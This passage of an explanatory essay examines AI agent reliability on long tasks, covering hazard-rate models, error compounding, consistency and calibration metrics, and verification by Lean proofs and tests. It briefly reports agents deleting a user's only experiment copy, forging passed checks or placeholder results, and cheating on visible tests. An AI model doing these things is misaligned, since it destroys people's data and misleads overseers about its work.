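| k | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 3 h 52 min | 10 min | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 1 h 49 min | 37 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 34 min | half a second | 31% |

A falling hazard rate makes success more likely on very long tasks and less likely on short ones, because more of the failures come early. It also lengthens the wait for dependable agents. If horizons double every 131 days and k stays the same, this agent's successors would reach a 99% horizon of 12 hours in a little over two years under a constant hazard rate, but in about three years and eight months at k = 0.6. Going from 99% to 99.9% at that length would take another 14 months under a constant hazard rate and another two years at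 k = 0.6.

The half-second in the last row shows why such figures shouldn't be taken literally. METR (2026) mentions research suggesting that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks, and most trivial tasks take longer than half a second. The Weibull curve probably underestimates how reliable people are on very short tasks, and it may underestimate agents too.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

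Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve on 14 language models, and each curve fitted better on seven. The two are nearly identical at success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the information is. Ord says that at a 99% success rate, the Weibull horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he found it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards horizons at this level as deeply uncertain.

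METR tried eleven alternatives to its usual method on Claude Opus 4.6 and tested how well the curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, while the Weibull curve and METR's usual curve performed about equally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, but its 50% and 80% figures imply horizons of about two minutes with the shared slope, 20 seconds with the usual curve and 8 seconds with the Weibull. All three estimates are reasonable and come from the same runs, but the longest is about 15 times the shortest.

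A few failures on very easy tasks can also change the whole fitted curve. METR replaced every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the agent's record. Occasional failures on short tasks had made the original logistic curve slope more gently, which raised the estimated success rate on long tasks.

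Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Some "one-hour" tasks therefore take 20 minutes and others take three hours, which flattens the curve and makes k look lower than it is. METR's Weibull horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a k of about 0.5, or about 0.66 after a rough correction for this noise. The correction is very uncertain, but it suggests that some of the apparent fall in the hazard rate is measurement error.

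More data would help tell the curves apart, but Hamilton estimates that doing so where failures are as rare as 1 in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of one another. METR's suite has 228 tasks. The extra tasks would also have to be very short, and a 30-second task may differ from a 12-hour task in ways other than length.

### Planting mistakes in a model's record

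These curves can't show whether one mistake causes another, because the researchers did not control when mistakes happened. Sinha and colleagues did control this, in a task where the model keeps a running total of numbers looked up one word at a time. Although each turn is easy, Qwen3-32B, the best model in their first experiment, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The error rate per turn also rose as the conversation went on.

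The two likely explanations were that models cope badly with long conversations of any kind, or that they react to their own earlier mistakes. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

When all the past answers were correct, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Very large models were nearly perfect. But when the past answers included mistakes, the large models got worse too, and they declined further as the share of mistakes rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of many wrong answers is another wrong answer. Since only the share of planted mistakes changed, this is strong evidence that mistakes cause further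 mistakes in these models.

Reasoning largely stopped earlier errors from making later answers less accurate. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. It may also have helped that the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the record, so the model approached each turn afresh. Deleting old turns from the record also helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

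Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column assumes that the error rate is constant and that no errors are corrected.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
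| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Adding numbers is also much simpler than office work. Sinha and colleagues say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

The experiment also doesn't test one way that errors spread, because a turn that correctly updates a false total still counts as right. Reasoning protects an agent from becoming more error-prone after a mistake, but it doesn't stop the agent from using a false fact it has already accepted, such as the wrong reporting year.

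### What happened in 2,518 real runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines real agent runs in the most detail. The team collected 1,851 runs on tasks in a computer terminal, 565 on repairs to real software projects and 102 on the analysis of biological data. The terminal runs averaged 33 steps and the software runs 28, and the longest run had 200. Most of the agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

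A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led the task away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first such step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed substantially on where the mistake was, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then sorted the mistakes into types.

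The agent made at least one mistake in about 1,120 runs. It still solved the task in 30.5% of them, and in 38.5% its written reasoning never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. About 84% of the failed terminal and software runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself, so someone who read only the end of the record would not have noticed a problem.

The 30.5% figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks, and the terminal runs made up about three quarters of the sample. Weighting the two equally would give about 45%. Rahman and colleagues call the findings on recovery "directional".

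Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether agents recovered from it. In software tasks, they recovered 76% of the time whether or not they noticed. In terminal tasks, they recovered 18% of the time if they noticed and 16% if they didn't. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of task to feedback. A failing software test exposes the mistake and a passing one confirms the repair, even if the agent never understands what it did wrong. Terminal tasks provide less feedback of this kind. The explanation is plausible, though the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. If it is right, the emissions report is more like a terminal task, because no test fails when the year is wrong.

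False beliefs play a larger part in starting failures than their share of all mistakes suggests. Errors of reasoning and planning, which include false assumptions and invented facts, made up 35% of all mistakes but 46% of first mistakes. Badly executed actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Many of the bad commands followed from a false belief the agent had held several steps earlier.

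Some runs did harm that a pass rate would not reveal, because the benchmark scored them as solved. In one, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. One AI judge flagged irreversible destructive actions in 3 solved runs and another flagged them in 14, or roughly 0.3% and 1.2% of all solved runs. Other agents misreported their own work, making failed jobs look finished by writing placeholder results, simulating a completed run or forging a passed check. They did this most often on open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check to expose them.

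The figures on first mistakes also leave out 588 runs, about 43% of the failures, in which the annotators could not point to any one mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that built up gradually.

### How far one mistake leads to another

Rahman and colleagues also measured how often one wrong step followed another. In software, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In the terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was therefore roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one.

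This clustering changes how errors are distributed across a firm's reports. Suppose the haulage firm's agent still gets 1% of its steps wrong overall, but gets 40% wrong immediately after an error. It would average two errors per 200-step report. About 30% of its reports would contain no errors, compared with 13% if errors were independent, and the rest would contain more errors on average than they would if errors were independent.

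Most streaks of wrong steps were short, and at these rates they average about 1.7 steps in software and 2.4 in the terminal. Yet four in five terminal runs with a mistake failed. Agents evidently resumed taking sensible steps without fixing their earlier mistakes. The models of recovery that answer LeCun's argument apply only if the agent gets the whole task back on track, which is much harder than getting the next step right.

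In the running-total task without reasoning, each mistake caused the next, but errors can also be more common after a wrong step when no mistake influences another. Suppose that an agent gets 1% of steps wrong in nine runs out of ten and 50% wrong in the tenth, perhaps because that task is beyond it, and that errors within each run are independent. Over all the runs together, 3.6% of steps would be wrong after a correct step and 42.5% after a wrong one, because a wrong step would probably have come from the run with the high error rate.

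Mistakes were spread unevenly across real runs. More than half of the terminal runs contained no labelled mistake, far more than one would expect if every run had the average error rates. Rahman and colleagues have some evidence that mistakes lead to other mistakes. Their AI judges classed 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as new, but only 39% of those in the last third, and traced the rest to earlier mistakes. However, the judges made these classifications after the fact, and two judges agreed only moderately well. It is still unknown how much of the 11-to-14-fold jump comes from mistakes causing other mistakes.

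### Whether success falls faster than independence predicts

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report in *Beyond pass@1* that agents do worse on long tasks than independent errors would predict. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person under 5 minutes to 59.8% on those of 5 to 30 minutes and 50.5% on those of 30 minutes to two hours. It was 52.1% on tasks of over two hours.

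Khanal and colleagues' main example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. They assumed that tasks of 30 minutes to two hours have about four times as many steps. If errors were independent, the model would then succeed on 33.0% of these longer tasks (0.758 to the fourth power). It succeeded on only 22.2%. They conclude that an agent which forms a wrong idea tends to stick with it.

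The conclusion depends on the factor of four. Tasks in the longer group take people at least six times as long as tasks in the shortest group. Raising each model's short-task success rate to the sixth power and averaging the results gives about 36%, but the models achieved 50.5%. Success therefore fell more slowly on this measure than independence predicts, in line with a k below 1. Neither measure is a good count of steps. Khanal and colleagues found that some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. As tasks got longer, partial-credit scores fell from 0.74 to 0.71 in document work and from 0.90 to 0.44 in software.

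Another result from Khanal and colleagues suggests that the longest tasks were harder from the beginning. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the agent had finished the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. The researchers interpret this as a sign that errors lead to more errors, but mistakes in earlier parts can't explain a failure in the first part.

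### How both patterns can be true

A falling hazard rate and the 11-to-14-fold jump could both occur in the same agent, even on the same task, because the hazard rate describes runs that haven't failed yet, while the jump comes just after a run has gone wrong. The agent could grow steadily less likely to make its first mistake and still go badly astray once it made one.

The evidence that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task is also weaker than it seems. METR's curves are based on whether an agent passed each task, not on when it went wrong. The hazard rate "falls as the task goes on" only in the sense that agents fail eight-hour tasks less often than their results on one-hour tasks would suggest. These are different tasks, and they may differ in difficulty per minute.

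Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard rate of 2% per hour, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 50% per hour. Across both kinds, an agent would succeed on 79% of one-hour tasks, 53% of four-hour tasks and 36% of 16-hour tasks. A single curve fitted to these results would show the hazard rate falling from 26% per hour at the start to about 3% after eight hours, even though the rate never changes within any task. The curve falls because nearly all the successes at longer lengths come from easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility for agents in a footnote to his first paper. The explanation holds equally well if mistakes cluster within each run, since what happens after the first fatal mistake doesn't affect when that mistake occurs.

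Agents' results vary a great deal between tasks of similar length. On tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 passed all six of METR's runs about a third of the time and failed all six about a third of the time. If it had had an even chance on every task, each figure would have been about 1 in 64. If it had an even chance on each of the remaining third of tasks, differences between tasks would account for two thirds of the variation in its results, and chance within tasks for one third. Differences between kinds of work are larger still. METR (2026) puts time horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research.

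So a k below 1 is weak evidence that agents correct themselves. The lower k for people is also weak evidence of self-correction, because that curve mixes people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty.

Differences between tasks can't explain everything, because results also vary when the same task is repeated. Chen and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over a very long period. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that broke down, and these rarely recovered. The breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with the model running out of room for its record. Chen and colleagues consider it useful to start by assuming that errors are independent, but they don't regard this as an established law. They suspect that long runs tend to end either well or catastrophically.

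### An experiment that would separate them

If an agent's failures are mostly confined to particular tasks, a firm can learn which jobs not to give it. But if they mostly come from earlier mistakes in the same run, the firm would gain more by stopping the run at the first error and restarting it from a clean record.

One half of the experiment would lengthen a single job without making it harder. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They lengthen short tasks by inserting further necessary steps or by joining several separate tasks into one. They have collected more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 and Claude models, and report that planning and memory errors come to dominate as tasks get longer. This suggests that even a job made of equal parts may get harder per part as it grows.

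The haulage firm could try this with invoices. Suppose its agent can process 12 similar invoices without a mistake 90% of the time. If the hazard rate is constant, it would process 96 without a mistake 43% of the time. If the hazard rate falls during a run, with k at 0.6, the figure would be 69%. About 30 runs would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. A result well below 43% would mean the agent gets worse as the run goes on.

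In the other half, the firm would plant mistakes, as Sinha and colleagues did, but in real work. It would pause a run that had gone well so far and make two copies of it. In one copy it would change a figure the agent had already entered, then let both copies continue. It would count only new mistakes on invoices unrelated to the changed figure. Since the task and the agent are the same in both copies, a higher error rate in the altered one would have to come from the planted mistake. About 20 pairs would probably be enough to detect an effect as large as the jump from 3% to 40% in the software runs. Detecting a doubling from 3% to 6% would take about 750 pairs.

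## Whether agents are becoming more dependable

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether its failures are predictable enough for a firm to plan around. Two agents might each get 90% of the haulage firm's emissions reports right, but one always fails on reports that include leased lorries, while the other fails at random.

Repeating the same tasks separates the two. If an agent has a chance p of succeeding at a task and makes k independent attempts, then

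$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

Researchers can measure how often an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts at a task, and how often it succeeds on every attempt. They average each figure over all the tasks. If an agent always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always completes the rest, both averages are 90%, however many attempts it makes. If it instead fails a random tenth of its attempts, then with eight attempts per task it succeeds at least once on almost 100% of tasks and all eight times on 43%.

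Real agents fall between these extremes. Khanal and colleagues cite a result from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 61% of the retail tasks on one try, but when it tried each task eight times, it succeeded all eight times on only 25% of them. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, that figure would have been about 2%, so the model must have done many tasks dependably and many others only sometimes.

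Consistency matters even though a firm will rarely run one report eight times. The firm will probably try an agent on a few jobs before trusting it with similar ones, and it can't learn much from those trials if the agent could succeed at a job today and fail at the same job tomorrow.

### How the Princeton team tested agents

Rabanser and colleagues divide their four properties of a dependable agent into twelve measures:

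| Property | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result; same kinds of action; same order of actions; same cost and time |
| Robustness | Success when tools fail; when data formats change; when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination (whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures); the Brier score, which reflects both |
| Safety | How often the agent keeps to the rules; how mild the violations are |

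The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The oldest models date from early 2024, and the newest, which include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, date from April and May 2026. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions with short factual answers that take several steps of browsing, calculation or reading files to find. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds, and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

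The team ran each task five times with the same instructions. They then had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user. In further runs, they injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls, or changed formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM for a departure time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

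### The same task several times

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task t, and there are T tasks, then

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a customer's refund in three runs out of five and refuses it in the other two. If approval is correct, $\hat{p}$ is 0.6 and the task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. Four approvals would score 0.36, and either five approvals or five refusals would score 1.

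A weak agent can score well on outcome consistency, because consistent failure counts as much as consistent success. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, answered only 13% of questions correctly, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 equalled the best in the study.

It is more useful to know how often a success would be followed by another success, and a failure by another failure. Both can be worked out from C and the agent's accuracy, a. With five runs per task, two runs of the same task disagree with frequency D = 0.625 × (1 − C), and

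$$P(\text{success repeats}) = 1 - \frac{D}{2a} \qquad P(\text{failure repeats}) = 1 - \frac{D}{2(1-a)}$$

The table applies these formulas to the scores on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Success repeats | Failure repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 0.58 | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.60 | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 0.73 | 84% | 82% |
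| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.83 | 93% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 0.73 | 82% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79% | 0.84 | 94% | 76% |

The consistency of OpenAI's models hardly changed, while that of Google's rose by about 0.1. But in all three pairs, successes became more repeatable and failures less so. This would happen if newer models sometimes succeed at tasks that older ones always failed. A successful trial is now better evidence that an agent can do a job, but a list of jobs not to give it is less useful, because GPT-5.5 would succeed about a third of the time on a task it had just failed.

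The evidence from τ-bench is much thinner. Outcome consistency there was 0.761 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.795 for GPT-5.2 and 0.829 for GPT-5.5, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* pages. These values fit three runs per task but not five. With three runs, a task scores 1 if the results agree and 1/9 if they don't, so the three models had mixed results on seven, six and five of the 26 tasks. A difference of two tasks over two years is too small to show whether consistency is improving, or how fast.

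The comparison may also be unfair to newer models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models don't let users change the temperature, so they ran at their default settings. Several of the newest models are reasoning models, so their runs were probably more random than those of most older models. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, and suggested that having more ways to solve a task makes their results vary more. The difference in settings could also account for some of the variation.

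### Whether agents can tell when they have failed

An agent that fails unpredictably can still be useful if it can flag its probable failures afterwards. The haulage firm could then accept reports given high confidence and send the others to a clerk.

Choosing which of an agent's reports to read requires discrimination more than calibration. If an agent gets 80% of its reports right and gives its confidence as 80% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't use those ratings to decide which reports to read. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct report has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

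| Model, on GAIA | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79% | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Calibration improved in all three pairs, which Rabanser and colleagues count among the clearest gains in the study. However, some of the improvement comes automatically with higher accuracy. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, so an agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash's calibration score is no higher than its accuracy. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower calibration score, but that score was 0.16 above its accuracy. Google's newer models are better calibrated mainly because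 they are right more often, and they seem to express less useful doubt than the older ones did.

Anthropic's models do better on this measure. Rabanser and colleagues single out Claude Opus 4.5 as well calibrated on GAIA. Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model, a fault that wastes a clerk's time but doesn't let errors through.

Discrimination fell in all three pairs on GAIA. On τ-bench it rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, but the second figure is imprecise because GPT-5.5 had only 16 failed runs. Discrimination can fall without models becoming worse at judging themselves, because once they stop making obvious mistakes, the remaining failures are presumably harder for anyone to notice, including the agent. The effect on the firm is the same whichever explanation is right.

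Suppose the agent writes 100 reports, 20 of them flawed, and the clerk reads the 50 with the lowest confidence. If confidence ratings for good and flawed reports follow bell curves of equal width, she leaves about 8 flawed reports unread at a discrimination of 0.57, about 5 at 0.72, and fewer than 1 at 0.95. Picking 50 reports at random would leave 10 flawed ones unread, so confidence ratings like those of Gemini 3.5 Flash would help her very little.

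### Rules, rewording and broken tools

Rule-following improved the most. On τ-bench, the rules include checking a customer's identity and charging the right amount. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in about 64% of its runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Nearly all of this improvement had happened by the end of 2025. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

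On GAIA, almost every model got a nearly perfect score for rule-following, but these scores are weak evidence of how often the models made factual errors. One of the rules, according to Rabanser and colleagues, forbids stating false information as fact. Claude 3 Haiku got 87% of the questions wrong, yet the judge, GPT-4o, found violations in only 1% of Haiku's work. Some of those failures may have been missing answers, but surely not nearly all of them. GPT-4o seems to have missed most of the false answers or not to have treated them as violations.

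Models also became less sensitive to wording. When the instructions were reworded, GPT-5.2 kept 73% of its normal accuracy on GAIA and GPT-5.5 kept 91%. Gemini's Flash models went from 69% to 88%, and its Pro models from 82% to 86%. This helps the haulage firm, because its two managers are unlikely to ask for the report in the same words.

Most models also coped almost perfectly with injected faults, but the test was milder than it sounds. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten would remain after all three retries, so the agent would encounter failures in only around 2% of its tool calls.

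### Whether reliability really lags behind accuracy

The conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy rests mostly on an overall score that averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that averaging doesn't hide rare disasters.

On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy averaged over the two benchmarks rises from 17% for Claude 3 Haiku to 80% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the overall reliability score rises only from 0.69 to 0.85. Reliability had less room to improve because it started much closer to its maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash closed about three quarters of the distance between Claude 3 Haiku and perfect accuracy, and about half of the distance to perfect reliability. Reliability still lags on this comparison, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

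The choice of what to average also limits how much the score can rise. Robustness makes up a third of it, and Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.92 on robustness, so later models had little room to improve. Within consistency, two thirds of the weight goes to whether the agent took the same route and used the same resources each time. Opening the invoices in a different order each month doesn't make the emissions report less accurate, though an auditor may care about it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that these choices are subjective and that some users should leave the route out.

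The team has also had to correct its work. The first version's formula for outcome consistency gave a zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored no better than three. Four outside readers noticed the mistake. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in the test software that was accessible to them, or from websites that host copies of the benchmark. It fixed both problems before publishing the final version, and Princeton reports that the overall trend still holds. The correction made agents look more consistent, but the dashboard still lists their outcome consistency as low.

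Two other limits matter more for unsupervised work. The team used only one harness for each benchmark, and a better one might change the results. The tasks were also short, with time limits of ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench. The limited evidence on longer tasks is consistent with the Princeton study. Claude Opus 4.6 solved far more of METR's longest tasks at least once than it solved every time. Khanal and colleagues tested open-weight models and found that the most capable ones were the most likely to have what they call a meltdown, in which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts looping or contradicting itself. This happened in up to 19% of runs. However, they detect meltdowns by a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses within a few steps, which might also happen when an agent is doing complicated work properly.

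A more fundamental objection is that the distinction will stop mattering once models are capable enough, because an agent that almost never fails can't be very inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of nearly perfect agents, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep making benchmarks harder.

This reply works better for benchmarks than for jobs. The emissions report doesn't get harder every year, so an improving agent may eventually do it so well that nobody needs to ask which reports it gets wrong. But if the firm then gives the agent the tax return and the insurance as well, the agent is again doing work it sometimes gets wrong. Consistency and discrimination will therefore matter as long as people keep delegating harder work as agents improve.

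### Newer models and a fairer test

In late November 2026, the Princeton dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, none newer than May, so it had no results for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.

Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, reports in *gpt 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* that a later model, GPT-5.6, did worse than its predecessor on a set of business workflows. In about two thirds of the cases that got worse, the agent either wrote a wrong value or did something extra, such as opening a duplicate ticket or making further changes after the correct one. The other eleven upgrades that Toloka compared all brought improvements, so this may be an exception. Toloka also could not rule out that OpenAI had changed how it ran the models between the two rounds of testing. Still, a firm that has found its agent dependable should probably repeat its trials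 after an upgrade.

A better test of whether dependability is catching up would compare models at the same accuracy. Researchers could run one of today's best models five times on each of 165 tasks, chosen to be hard enough that it succeeds on about 63% of runs, as GPT-5.5 did on GAIA. If outcome consistency were still about 0.60, newer models would be more dependable only because they fail less often. If it were 0.85, two runs of the same task would have different outcomes 9% of the time instead of 25%. A task that succeeded once would succeed again 93% of the time, and one that failed would fail again 87% of the time, so the firm could plan around the failures, though there would still be many. If discrimination had also risen from 0.76 to 0.95, the firm could find most of the remaining failures by reading only the reports in which the agent had expressed low confidence.

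## Whether checking catches the errors that remain

An agent's stated confidence reveals only some of its errors, so a firm needs a separate verifier to catch the rest. The number of undetected errors is n × e × (1 − d), and the verifier determines d, the share of errors corrected in time. The most reliable verifiers cover the fewest kinds of error. A proof checker almost never passes a false inference, but it checks only inferences. A clerk reading the emissions report could notice any kind of error but might miss them all.

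### Proof checkers

A proof checker works on proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. The person or model writing the proof has to spell out every definition and inference. A small program called the kernel then confirms that each line follows from the axioms or earlier lines, and rejects the proof if one doesn't. It applies the same fixed rules of logic to every line, so errors are no easier to hide in a long proof than in a short one.

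The largest recent case began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the manuscripts reported progress on 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, wasn't surprised that one error spread to three papers, and suspects that people will find more errors.

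Nobody had checked the three withdrawn papers in Lean, although about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). This is consistent with Lean catching sign errors, but it is weak evidence because all three withdrawals go back to a single mistake. Even if Lean caught nothing, one mistake would have had about a 55% chance of being in the manuscripts without code. A better reason to trust Lean is that it rejects inferences that don't follow, and a wrong sign that matters to a proof produces such an inference.

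Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers, whereas Lean's natural numbers include zero. A careless version of the theorem therefore has an obvious counterexample, 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this version as a well-formed statement but reject any attempted proof. A misstatement that makes a theorem too weak is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because Lean can accept a proof of the weak version, while people tend to notice the false one when they can't prove it.

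Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. The presence of Lean code therefore doesn't show that Lean has checked a paper's main result.

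Reading the formal statement can itself be a big job. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. To be sure that the statement is right, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

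The written proof can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. A model translated the written proof into Lean, but according to the paper, the formal proof follows a different argument. The theorem can still be true and properly proved, but anyone reusing the written argument can't rely on Lean's check of a different one. The paper also shows that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in every case. This is a worst-case result, so we can't infer from it how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

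The haulage firm could run into the same problem. Even a flawless formal proof that the emissions total equals the sum of the invoices from January to December would not reveal that the report covers the wrong year.

Checkers can also have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes one in how Lean extracts part of a text. When a program asked for one character at an absurdly distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Anyone could combine these two results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and that contradiction could then be used to prove anything. The bug was not in the kernel, the Lean team fixed it within five days, and the list of axioms that Lean prints on request would have exposed such a proof. Such bugs matter more when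 a model is searching for any way to make a proof pass.

Formal proof used to take far too much work for most purposes, but the effort required is falling fast. Buzzard holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the result, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Ordinary papers need far fewer resources. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results. As proofs take less work, reading the statements being proved makes up more of the remaining effort.

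### Tests

Tests are the nearest thing to a proof checker in everyday programming. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer. It proves nothing about other inputs. If a fault affects a share x of inputs, then m randomly chosen tests all miss it with probability

$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-x)^m$$

A fault that affects one input in a hundred has a 37% chance of going undetected in 100 tests and a 5% chance in 300. A computer can usually run 300 tests easily.

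The more serious limit is that tests reflect what their author believed. If the emissions agent writes both the program that selects the invoices and its tests, both will use the calendar year, so every test will pass. Agents also sometimes cheat on tests they can see. Among the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 71% of the failures ended on a step that looked correct, and only the benchmark's own tests, which someone else had written, exposed them.

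### Voting

Most office work has no proof checker and few tests, but a firm can ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this idea to an extreme with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

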